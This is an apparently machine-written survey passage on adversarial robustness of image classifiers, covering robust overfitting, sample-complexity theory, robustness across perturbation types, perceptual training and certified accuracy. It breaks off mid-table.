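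For those networks, planted adversarial examples like the ones Zhang and colleagues used can at least measure how often an attack misses errors that are known to exist, though real errors may be harder to find. If a single new attack cut the accuracy of a standard PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network by tens of points within 8/255, it would show that robustness measured by attacks can't be trusted, even after years of agreement among older attacks. If the new attack used only gradients, it would also refute Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that PGD is a universal first-order adversary.

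## Whether robustness learned in training holds on new inputs

Adversarial training lowers the worst-case loss on the training images, but a defence has to work on images the network has never seen. Even with a perfect attack in the inner loop, the network could resist every permitted change to all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and still fail on new ones.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD until it fitted the whole training set under attack. On test images, its accuracy under attack was about 50 points lower, at 47%. It classified about 87% of the unaltered test images correctly, so most of the drop was in robustness. On MNIST the gap was small, with around 90% accuracy under attack on new digits.

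### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, followed this gap during training. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 against PGD at ε = 8/255 and tracked its robust error, the share of attacked images it got wrong. As is common, they reduced the size of the parameter updates during training, in this case after 100 and 150 passes through the training set. Soon after the first reduction, robust error on the test images fell to 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

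| Dataset and perturbation set | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers), ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Mądry and colleagues had cited the steady fall in training loss as evidence that their method worked. These results show that the loss can keep falling while the network becomes less robust on new images.

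The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that did best during training. Differences in when training stopped also explain most of the apparent advantage of TRADES over plain PGD training. Zhang and colleagues had reported 56.6% accuracy under attack for TRADES and 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached 57.7% on the same type of network and against the same attack. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of training, its accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%.

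Using the test images to choose when to stop training would be a form of cheating, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images for that choice. On a smaller network, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best stopping point in hindsight.

The standard remedies for overfitting did not beat early stopping on that smaller network. Penalties on large weights left robust error at 53.0% or 55.2% at the end of training, depending on the type of penalty. Covering part of each training image gave 48.8%, and blending pairs of images gave 49.1%. These remedies did not prevent overfitting at weak settings and kept the network from learning enough at strong ones. None got below 46.3% at any point in training, so they did little to improve on the lowest error that early stopping already captures.

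More data was the exception. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled photographs and used an ordinary classifier to label them, robust error fell to 40.2% with early stopping. Later researchers have used synthetic images in the same way. Larger networks also had lower robust error, but their final results were still worse than their best results during training.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that overfitting on CIFAR-10 is much milder when the attacker has a smaller perturbation limit (ε = 2/255 rather than 8/255). The paper lists several competing explanations for overfitting, including errors in the training labels.

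### Why robustness can take more examples

Schmidt and colleagues suspected that CIFAR-10 is too small to train a standard network robustly. To show that such a shortage is possible, they analysed a simple problem with two classes, each a round Gaussian cloud of points in d dimensions. The two centres are opposite each other across the origin.

Suppose that d = 3,072, every coordinate of the first centre is 1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4. To estimate the signs of the coordinates, the learner takes a single example, multiplies it by its label (+1 or −1), and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is then 1 or −1 plus noise four times as large. On a new input, the effects of the noise mostly cancel across the 3,072 values, and the classifier is wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

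The score for the correct label averages 1 per input value, but an ℓ∞ attacker can lower it by ε times the average size of a weight. When the classifier learns from one example, noise makes the average weight size 3.29, so an attacker with ε = 0.3 lowers the score by 0.99 per value and raises the error rate to about 48%. When it averages ten examples, the average weight size falls to 1.31, and the same attack lowers the score by only 0.39 per value. The classifier then makes fewer than one error in a million under attack.

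Schmidt and colleagues prove the general version. If the noise grows no faster than a constant times d^(1/4), one example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy in any number of dimensions. Robustness at a fixed ε takes a number of examples that grows roughly as

ε²√d,

apart from a logarithmic factor. The lower bound applies to every learning algorithm, so no cleverer form of training can avoid it.

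In their second problem, every input value is 1 or −1, as in a picture with only black and white pixels, and each class is a fixed pattern with many of its values flipped at random. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every value back to 1 or −1 erases any change smaller than 1, so it needs no extra examples. This fits the thresholds that Mądry and colleagues found in their MNIST network.

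The amount of extra training data needed for robustness therefore depends on the data and on the type of classifier, and we can't work out from either problem how many photographs CIFAR-10 would need. Schmidt and colleagues got more direct evidence by experimenting with training sets of different sizes. On SVHN, as the training set grew, accuracy on unaltered images stopped improving well before accuracy under attack did.

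### When robust optimisation fails and a vote succeeds

Other theorists look for guarantees that hold for every data distribution. They measure the richness of a class of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. For classifiers that divide a plane with a straight line, it is 3. Without an attacker, any class with a finite VC dimension can be learned simply by collecting enough examples and picking a member of the class that fits them.

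In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) prove that this recipe can fail when there is an attacker, even for a class with a VC dimension of 1. A small example with 300 inputs shows why. Their perturbation sets do not overlap, and the right label is always "+". Each classifier in the class answers "+" everywhere except at 100 points, its flaws, which lie in the perturbation sets of 100 different inputs. No two classifiers share a flaw. The real data contain only 200 of the inputs, and one classifier has all its flaws around the other 100, so it is perfectly robust on the real data.

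A learner that has seen 100 of the 200 real inputs can find a classifier with no flaws around those. But the classifier's 100 flaws must then lie around the remaining 200 inputs, half of which are real, and the learner cannot tell from the training data which half. On average, 50 of the flaws lie around real inputs, so an attacker succeeds on 25% of the real inputs even though the training error under attack is zero. Montasser and colleagues combine such classes of every size to obtain a class for which no number of examples is enough.

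A majority vote of any three classifiers solves the problem. No two classifiers share a flaw, so at least two of the three correctly answer "+" at every point. The vote is not in the class, so a learner confined to the class cannot find it. Montasser and colleagues prove that a learner free to leave the class can robustly learn any class of finite VC dimension, for any perturbation set. The number of examples their method needs might grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

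Robust optimisation over a fixed network architecture also chooses from a single class, so it could fail in the same way. But the class above is contrived, since it leaves out the obvious rule of always answering "+". Neural networks are far more flexible, and a large network can represent a vote among smaller ones. The theorem shows that low robust training error doesn't guarantee robustness on new inputs, but it doesn't show that the same failure explains why networks overfit on CIFAR-10.

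### What changed in 2026

*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (early 2025) still described the known bounds on the number of training examples needed for robust learning as exponential in the VC dimension. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved a bound that grows only linearly. The method draws many random samples from the training set, runs robust optimisation on each, and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved the same result with a similar method, and also found the best possible rate for problems where no classifier in the class is perfectly robust. In the worst case over all distributions, robust learning therefore needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor.

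Hanneke and Shaeiri give a short proof for the case where a perfectly robust classifier exists. Each classifier in the vote trains on roughly a random half of the examples and is right on every permitted change to them, so its mistakes can only be on examples it did not train on. A class with a small VC dimension can produce only a limited number of patterns of mistakes, and a pattern with many mistakes can arise from only a small share of the random halves. Most of the classifiers can therefore be wrong together on only a few examples. If one leaves out each training example in turn and trains the vote on the others, the number of left-out examples it gets wrong is at most 60 times the VC dimension. For a VC dimension of 10, about 60,000 examples are enough to bring the expected robust error down to 1%.

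This result is compatible with that of Schmidt and colleagues, because it concerns guarantees for every distribution and theirs concerns an unusually easy one. Linear classifiers on 3,072 values have a VC dimension of about 3,072, so a guarantee for every distribution takes thousands of examples with or without an attacker. With the Gaussian clouds, ordinary accuracy takes one example, while the number needed for robustness grows with the square root of the number of input values, which is about 55 here. An attacker can therefore increase the number of examples needed for an easy problem without increasing the number needed for the hardest ones.

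The new theorems are still far from practical use. They assume that each round of robust optimisation finds the exact minimum, which PGD training cannot guarantee. Montasser also proves that for some classes the number of training runs must grow exponentially with the VC dimension, however many examples are available, though for many natural classes it grows much more slowly. With 50,000 images, the theorems give no useful guarantee for a network with millions of parameters, because its VC dimension is typically in the millions and the bound on its robust error is therefore above 100%.

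Results for particular networks and data can be more informative. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) analyses a two-layer transformer that fits its training data almost perfectly under attack and still has a small robust error on new data. This requires a strong enough signal relative to the noise and a small enough perturbation. Similarly, overfitting on CIFAR-10 is worse with perturbations of 8/255 than with 2/255. Some such assumption seems necessary, because *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites a proof that general bounds on robust error for new inputs must get worse as the dimension grows unless the problem has additional structure.

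### A certificate for nearby distributions

One training method does come with a guarantee for new data. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replace the fixed ball with a price. The attacker may move an input z₀ to any point z, but pays γ times the squared distance. Training minimises the average of

φ(z₀) = max over z of [ L(θ, z) − γ‖z − z₀‖² ].

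This makes the inner problem solvable. The loss of a smooth network may have many peaks, but its upward curvature is limited. Subtracting the penalty adds downward curvature everywhere, and if γ is large enough, this outweighs the upward curvature of the loss. The difference then has a single peak, which gradient steps reliably find. Because exactly one perturbation is the worst, the conditions of Danskin's theorem also hold.

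The certificate concerns the expected loss over a whole distribution. Let ρ be the attacker's budget, the average squared distance by which inputs may move. The attacker can spend it evenly or move a few inputs a long way. With high probability over the choice of training set, the expected loss under any such attack is at most

γρ + (average of φ over the training set) + (a sampling term).

If γ = 2, ρ = 0.05 and the average of φ is 0.10, the expected loss is at most 0.20, leaving aside the sampling term. Since a wrong prediction has a cross-entropy loss of at least 0.69, the attacker can cause errors on at most 29% of inputs. Unlike the certificates for single images, this one does not show which inputs are safe.

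The sampling term shrinks as the training set grows, but it increases with the size of the network. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the full bound may be too large for practical use where security is critical, and they left out the sampling term when they plotted the certificate against measured losses. The method also excludes ReLU networks because their loss has kinks. On MNIST, with a smooth network, the single-peak condition held for 98% of the training digits. A large γ corresponds to small perturbations. For large perturbations, the guarantee disappears and the method becomes a heuristic like PGD training. In their tests, it matched or beat other methods against imperceptible changes but did worse against large ones.

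### What a test set can establish

Nobody needs a theory of learning to find out how robust a finished network is on new images of the same kind. A test set is enough. Suppose that a network has a certified accuracy of 60% on 10,000 test images. The standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0049,

so the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about one percentage point. For all images from the same source, certified accuracy is very likely between 59% and 61%.

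For accuracy under a fixed attack, the same margin covers only the random choice of test inputs. A better attack could lower the measured accuracy by much more than a percentage point.

The calculation assumes that nobody used the test images to choose the network. Picking the best of 200 versions on the test set could inflate the result, though with 10,000 images Hoeffding's inequality still limits the error to about two points. The calculation also assumes that future images come from the same distribution. If a tenth of a system's inputs are night photographs, with a certified accuracy of 20%, the overall figure drops from 60% to 56%. An attacker can submit only images from the uncertified 40%. A certificate for an individual image remains valid in both cases, because it does not depend on where the image came from.

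Researchers have not settled why adversarially trained networks are so much less robust on test images than on training images. They could train the same network on more and more freshly collected images from one source, with early stopping, and measure the gap in robustness each time. If the gap closed, the cause would be a shortage of data, as Schmidt and colleagues suspected. If it stopped shrinking while still large, the training method or the architecture would be the more likely cause. Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether a majority vote among adversarially trained networks would reduce overfitting. It would be worth comparing such a vote with a single network that uses the same total computation. Researchers would need adaptive attacks for this comparison, because the output of a majority vote changes in jumps and can mask gradients.

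## Whether training against one kind of change protects against others

A guarantee for a perturbation set holds against every attack method, including future ones, but only inside the set. A network could correctly classify every image in an ℓ∞ ball and still misclassify one just outside it, so protection beyond the set has to be measured or proved separately.

### How little one norm ball covers of another

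The largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside the usual ℓ∞ ball for CIFAR-10 has a radius of 8/255, or 0.031, because an ℓ2 attacker may put the whole change into a single pixel value. Researchers usually test ℓ2 robustness at a radius of about 0.5, which is sixteen times as large. In ℓ2 distance, the corners of the same ℓ∞ ball are 1.74 from the original image, and a random point in the ball is about 1.0 away. The largest ℓ∞ ball that fits inside the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 has a radius of 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255.

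Enlarging one ball until it contains the other lets an attacker make much larger changes. An ℓ∞ ball that contained the ℓ2 test ball would need ε = 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every picture into the same flat grey. An ℓ2 ball that contained the ℓ∞ ball would need a radius of 1.74, enough to turn a whole pixel from black to white.

Rotations and shifts are outside both balls. If a CIFAR-10 picture whose left half is black and right half is white is moved one pixel to the right, one column of 32 pixels changes from white to black, so 96 values (three per pixel) change by the full range. The ℓ2 length of this change is √96 ≈ 9.8, almost twenty times the usual test radius, although most people would not notice it.

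If a network is certified against two sets of changes to the same image, no attack from either set can succeed, but an attack that combines changes from both may. For example, suppose the ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 and the ℓ2 budget is 0.5. Moving every value by 4/255 and then one of them by a further 0.25 uses half of each budget, but the combined change is outside both certified sets.

### What ℓ∞ training protects in practice

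Measured protection extends much further than the geometry guarantees. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested an ordinary PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network. It kept 46.1% accuracy under AutoAttack in the ℓ∞ ball it was trained on, and 54.0% under ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.5, which were not used in training.

The protection weakens as changes get larger, and it depends on the kind of change. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tested a similar network against larger ℓ2 changes, of radius 1, and found it was 19.2% accurate. Its accuracy was 54.5% against an attack that shifts an image's colours, but only 4.8% against one that slightly warps the image. An undefended network scored almost zero against all three attacks.

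In 2017, Mądry and colleagues had already tested their ℓ∞-trained networks against changes outside the set used in training. Their MNIST network was at least as accurate against changes smaller than the training radius of 0.3 as it was at that radius. Its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond 0.3, probably because the thresholds in its first layer block only small changes. The same network seemed very resistant to ℓ2 attacks, with good accuracy even at a radius of 4.5. That is fifteen times the radius of the largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside its ℓ∞ ball, and changes of that size can confuse people.

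Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, showed that this ℓ2 result was misleading. On MNIST, ℓ∞ training causes a network to mask gradients for attacks in other norms. An ℓ2 attacker could succeed by making large changes to a few pixels, but below the threshold the gradient does not show which pixels to change.

They then trained an MNIST network against gradient attacks in three norms: ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. The network appeared to resist all three, but attacks that use no gradients reduced its accuracy to 52%. Adversarial training with strong attacks can therefore produce gradient masking by itself, at least on MNIST. Tests on kinds of changes not used in training need to include gradient-free attacks, even when the network's robustness to the changes it was trained on has held up for years.

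### When resisting one change means yielding to another

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that it can be impossible for a model to have two kinds of robustness at once. They used a task from Tsipras and colleagues in which one strong feature (+1 or −1) usually matches the label and thousands of weak features are each slightly correlated with it.

In this example, different classifiers withstand different attackers. Only the strong feature is reliable against small ℓ∞ changes. An ℓ1 attacker who can change the features by a total of 2 can flip the strong feature, but would need a total change of about 333 to reverse the lean of the 3,072 weak ones. A classifier that adds up the weak features therefore withstands this attacker more than 99.8% of the time.

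No classifier can do well against both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ1 attacker. The ℓ∞ attacker can make the weak features of inputs labelled +1 indicate −1, and the ℓ1 attacker can flip the strong feature of inputs labelled −1. Both attacks produce the same distribution of inputs, in which the strong feature mostly indicates +1 and the weak ones −1. Whatever the classifier answers on these inputs, it is wrong for one of the two labels. The same holds with the labels exchanged, so the error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, which is no better than always answering "+1".

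Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar conflict between ℓ∞ changes and small rotations or shifts. Moving the weak features around has no effect because they are interchangeable, but a shift can hide the strong feature among them. With shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, the strong feature can end up in any of 49 places. A classifier can ignore all those places and rely on the remaining weak features, but then an ℓ∞ attacker can defeat it. They also cite experiments by Engstrom and colleagues in which greater ℓ∞ robustness sometimes made real networks more vulnerable to rotations and shifts.

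People recognise pictures after small changes of all these kinds, so the conflict cannot be absolute for natural images. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, however, networks trained against several kinds of change usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained against each kind alone.

Combining two attacks does not always produce a stronger one. For a linear classifier, a mixture of two norm-ball attacks never does more damage than the stronger of the two. If the full ℓ∞ budget lowers the score by 1.0 and the full ℓ1 budget lowers it by 0.8, half of each lowers it by 0.9. The CIFAR-10 networks behaved similarly. But mixing ℓ∞ changes with rotations produced a stronger attack, both in theory and on trained networks. In the theoretical task, an attacker with half as many places to hide the strong feature can do almost as much damage, and can still use half of the ℓ∞ budget.

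### Attacks kept back for testing

If designers know which attacks a benchmark uses, they can train against them. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed ImageNet-UA, a set of six attacks meant only for testing. One attack limits the size of the change by its ℓ1 norm, and another warps the image. The others alter the compressed JPEG version of the image or add fog, snow or a striped noise pattern, with the details chosen to mislead the network. The larger changes are plainly visible.

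Accuracy under different attacks is hard to compare because some attacks are stronger than others. Kang and colleagues therefore add up a network's accuracy at six sizes of an attack and divide by the best accuracy that adversarial training against that attack achieves. A score of 100 means the network does as well as if its designers had known the attack in advance. The table shows results for some of their 48 adversarially trained networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with ℓ2 radii converted to a 0-to-1 pixel scale.

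| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Mean score on the six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, radius 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Training at a small ℓ∞ radius tripled the score on unseen attacks. Raising the radius beyond 8/255 kept improving the ℓ∞ score up to a point but lowered the score on unseen attacks, so a researcher who tested only ℓ∞ attacks would have chosen the wrong network. The best ℓ2-trained network did better on unseen attacks than the ℓ∞-trained networks and almost as well on ℓ∞ attacks. Training against both norms took twice the computation and added only 0.2 points.

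Testing at only one strength could wrongly suggest that robustness transfers. The ℓ2-trained network seemed to resist slight warping, but tests with larger amounts showed that hardly any robustness had carried over.

AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits rather than on adversarial examples, raised a standard network's mean score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy. A score of 23.2 is still less than half that of the best ℓ2 network. Kang and colleagues used attacks that aim for one randomly chosen wrong label. This is harder than causing any error, so their scores would probably be lower if any wrong label counted as a success.

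### Training on several norm balls

The obvious way to cover more attacks is to train on a union of perturbation sets. For each image, the trainer can run one attack per set and use either all the results or only the most damaging one. The method in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* instead runs a single attack, which at each iteration tries a step for each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

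Wang and colleagues instead train a separate copy of the network for each task. They regularly average the copies' parameters into a shared network, and each copy then continues training from it. The table shows their results for a wide network on CIFAR-10, at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 and ℓ2 radius 128/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ AutoAttack | ℓ2 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ only | 87.3% | 46.1% | 54.0% |
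| One attack, choosing among norms at each step | 86.3% | 46.7% | 67.1% |
| Averaged copies: unaltered images and ℓ∞ | 91.0% | 52.9% | 59.0% |
| Averaged copies: ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 88.1% | 53.3% | 68.1% |

Replacing the copy trained on unaltered images with one trained on ℓ2 attacks added 9 points of ℓ2 robustness and lowered clean accuracy by 3 points, without reducing ℓ∞ robustness. Robustness in these two norms therefore conflicts much less than the theoretical task suggests. On ImageNet, at half the radii, the method hardly improved on ordinary adversarial training, which already kept 62.3% accuracy under the ℓ2 attack.

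Wang and colleagues also report a "union" score of 60.7% for the last network in the table, but this is the average of the two AutoAttack figures. An attacker who can choose between the norms needs only one attack to succeed. The share of images that survive both attacks cannot exceed 53.3%, and the two figures alone don't rule out a share as low as 21.4%.

Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between the average and worst case for leading CIFAR-10 models tested against several norms. The same survey describes MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the worst attack, the models did worse than random guessing. This is possible because an attacker can make a classifier wrong on every image if its output depends on the image, whereas a classifier that always outputs "cat" is right on 10% of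 CIFAR-10 images regardless of the attack.

### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw and colleagues tried to replace the list of norm balls with a single set of all the changes a person would not notice. Nobody can compute that set exactly, so they approximated it with a distance called LPIPS. LPIPS compares two images by running both through a neural network, rescaling the activations at every layer, and taking the ℓ2 distance between the results. Two images are close if they produce similar activations, even if many of their pixel values differ.

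They checked this distance against human judgement. Online participants saw an original image and an altered one for a second each and said whether they were the same. They gave about 14,000 answers, covering seven kinds of attack at three sizes. The average LPIPS distance for each attack had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed it. Different kinds of attack that were equally noticeable also had similar LPIPS distances, while their ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances varied widely. A single LPIPS radius can therefore cover changes that would require a very large norm ball.

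Training then works as it does with PGD, except that the attack must stay within an LPIPS radius. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 against four attacks that were not used in perceptual training. "All four" is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack, and the last column gives accuracy against the strongest attack within an LPIPS radius of 0.5.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1.0 | Warping | Recolouring | All four | Perceptual attack |
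|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst of the four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Perceptual, distance from the network itself | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| Perceptual, distance from a separate network | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

Perceptual training slightly outperformed training on all four attacks and took about a quarter of the time. When a separate network measured the distance, perceptual training even beat networks trained specifically against warping or recolouring. On the 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best version kept 32.5% accuracy against five unseen attacks together, compared with 12.3% for the best single-norm training. However, perceptual training gave lower ℓ∞ accuracy than PGD training, and the most robust CIFAR-10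 version lost 15 points of clean accuracy.

It is questionable whether these attacks were really unseen. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, point out that the perceptual attack was the strongest one tested and that the set of changes it allows contains much of the other attacks' sets. Laidlaw and colleagues' own results support this, since almost every image that an ℓ2 or warping attack could break was also vulnerable to the perceptual attack. The method therefore works mostly by training on a wider set of changes rather than by carrying robustness from one set to another. This is a good way to defend a network, but it provides little evidence about robustness to changes outside the wider set, such as a visible sticker.

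The network is also not robust throughout the wider set. The most robust CIFAR-10 version was trained at an LPIPS radius of 1, and an attack at half that radius reduced its accuracy to 9.8%, slightly below what it would score by always giving the same answer. Its resistance to the four narrower attacks is therefore only a measured result, since a guarantee by inclusion would require robustness to everything in the perceptual set.

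### A bound for unforeseen attacks

Dai and colleagues call an attacker foreseen if the model was trained against every change the attacker can make. The worst loss from such an attacker cannot exceed the worst loss over the changes used in training. They call an attacker unforeseen if it can make all of those changes and others, and they ask how much more loss it can cause.

Their answer depends on "variation", the largest distance between the features a network computes for any two images in a perturbation set, averaged over original images. Let S be the training set of perturbations, T the attacker's larger set, and V(T) the variation over T. Then

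worst loss over T ≤ worst loss over S + c × V(T), with both losses averaged over images,

where c limits how fast the loss can change as the features change. The proof is short. The original image belongs to both sets, so the worst loss over S is at least the loss there. Moving from the original to the worst point in T changes the features by no more than their variation over T, and therefore changes the loss by no more than c times that distance.

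If the features are the network's final scores and the loss is cross-entropy, c is √2, or about 1.41. If the worst loss over S is then 0.40 and the variation over T is 0.25, the worst loss over T is at most about 0.75.

The defender does not know T and so cannot compute V(T). Dai and colleagues therefore assume that variation over T is at most some increasing function of variation over S. Reducing variation over S, which the defender can measure, then lowers the limit on variation over T. For linear features, such a function exists between norm balls, provided the features do not stretch some directions vastly more than others. Doubling a ball's radius, for example, exactly doubles the variation.

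Such a function need not exist. If S contains only the unaltered image, every network has zero variation over S, however much its output varies elsewhere. The MNIST thresholds come close to this case because they remove most of the variation inside the ball but not just outside it. Dai and colleagues measured variation on 315 saved versions of CIFAR-10 networks for each training norm and found that it grew moderately from smaller norm balls to larger or combined ones. This is evidence about those networks and sets, but it proves nothing about an unknown set. Gradient searches can also miss the largest variation, so the measured values may be too low.

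They also used the bound to design a training method, variation regularisation, which adds the variation over S to the training loss. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 and tested it on a union of larger ℓ∞ changes, ℓ2 changes, warping and recolouring. Variation regularisation raised accuracy on the union from 2.5% to 12.6%, but lowered clean accuracy from 82.8% to 72.9%. Accuracy on the original ℓ∞ changes rose slightly, from 47.5% to 48.8%. The relative improvement on the union is large, but 12.6% is only slightly better than the 10% a classifier would get by always giving the same answer.

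Adding the same term to perceptual training worked better. Accuracy under the strongest perceptual attack rose from 9.8% to 30.8%, and clean accuracy rose from 71.6% to 72.5%. Accuracy against the four narrower attacks together rose by only one point, to 28.8%. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be loose and may predict the actual loss poorly.

### More data without adversarial training

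A network trained on enough varied pictures might become robust to many kinds of change without training on attacks. Zimmerli, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 existing models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They used six groups of changes: random colour adjustments, two types of geometric mask, inserted objects, common corruptions such as blur, and artistic renderings. For each group, they measured the success rate, the share of previously correct answers that became wrong.

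On average, the success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for every tenfold increase in training data. But larger datasets usually go with larger models. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, a tenfold increase in data accounted for a reduction of only 0.46 points, and a tenfold increase in model size accounted for 12.5 points. At that rate, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, more than 18,000 times as many, would lower the success rate by about 2 points.

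The separation is uncertain because the 36 models also differ in design, training method and data quality. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, learned from 142 million carefully selected images, and attacks on it succeeded 10.3% of the time. Two models trained on about 155 times as much data were almost as robust. But among models of the same CLIP design, those with more data were nearly always more robust. More data therefore probably helps a given model, though a large, poorly selected collection can help less than a small, well-selected one.

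None of the six groups used gradients to search for each model's weaknesses, so they test something much easier than resistance to PGD. In Kang and colleagues' tests, training a network on about a billion images raised its mean score on their six unseen attacks from 13.4 to 19.0, but its ℓ∞ score only from 2.5 to 3.0. More training data alone seems to help networks tolerate visible changes while leaving them almost defenceless against small optimised ones.

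Zimmerli and colleagues also trained a standard network on images with geometric masks. It could then handle masks with new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not new colours. People see all of these as variations on the same disturbance. The six people in the study stayed above 93% accuracy even when the masks were nearly half opaque, and a new colour would presumably have made little difference to them.

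### Whether one wider set could be enough

A single perceptual set can contain small ℓ2 balls, warping and recolouring. But the set must be narrow enough that no change in it alters the true label, and a network must be able to withstand every change in it. People could check the first condition by labelling the most extreme images in the set. Current networks fail the second condition, since even the best perceptual result above leaves more than two thirds of images vulnerable.

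For a convincing positive result, researchers would fix the set of changes in advance and train a network on it. Independent attackers would then search the whole set with adaptive attacks, including gradient-free ones. If accuracy stayed high, the network would be protected to the same extent against every narrower attack inside the set. Proofs over the set would guarantee this, but only for LPIPS distance, which only approximates what people notice. To test protection beyond the set, other researchers would have to invent new changes after training and check that they were outside it.

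To look for evidence against a universal defence, researchers could train networks of increasing size against two kinds of change, both separately and together. If the jointly trained networks did much worse than the separately trained ones on natural images at every size, the conflict between the two kinds of robustness would probably come from the data as well as from today's training methods. A shrinking gap would suggest that the networks had been too small or the training too weak. The conflict between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 robustness on CIFAR-10 already looks mild in Wang and colleagues' results, so pairing ℓ∞ changes with rotations or warping would be a more informative test.

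## Why provable accuracy trails measured accuracy

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the best certified accuracy is well below the accuracy measured under attack. The table compares strong certified and measured results on CIFAR-10.

| Perturbation set | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 73.6% (clean 88.6%) | 65.1% (clean 79.2%) |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 53.3% (clean 88.1%) | 41.8% (clean about 55%) |
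| ℓ2 | 68.1% at radius 128/255 (clean 88.1%) | 55.8% at radius 108/255 (clean 92.7%) |

Both figures for 2/255 come from Melis and colleagues. The other two attack figures are for the network Wang and colleagues trained against both norms. Larger networks trained on more data do better under attack, so the gap between the record measured and certified accuracies is wider than the table shows. The 41.8% figure comes from *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), which added computer-generated images to the training of SortNet, a network with a built-in Lipschitz limit. The certified ℓ2 figure is for LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues' large Lipschitz network.

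In Wang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, ordinary adversarial training kept 62.3% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of radius 64/255. LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 41.2% at the smaller radius of 36/255, and its clean accuracy is only 57.0%. Randomized smoothing does better, though its guarantees have a small chance of being wrong. It had already reached 49% certified accuracy at the larger radius of 0.5 in 2019. The best smoothing methods now use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the added noise before classifying. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports a method that is 9 to 12 times faster, but the diffusion-based methods still have the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet.

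### Attack and verifier on the same network

The networks that hold the records differ in size, design and training data, so comparing their accuracies mixes several causes. Running an attack and a verifier on the same network helps to separate these causes. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) did this for pairs of CIFAR-10 networks with the same seven-layer design. One network in each pair was trained against PGD, and the other was trained to be easy to verify.

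| Radius | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
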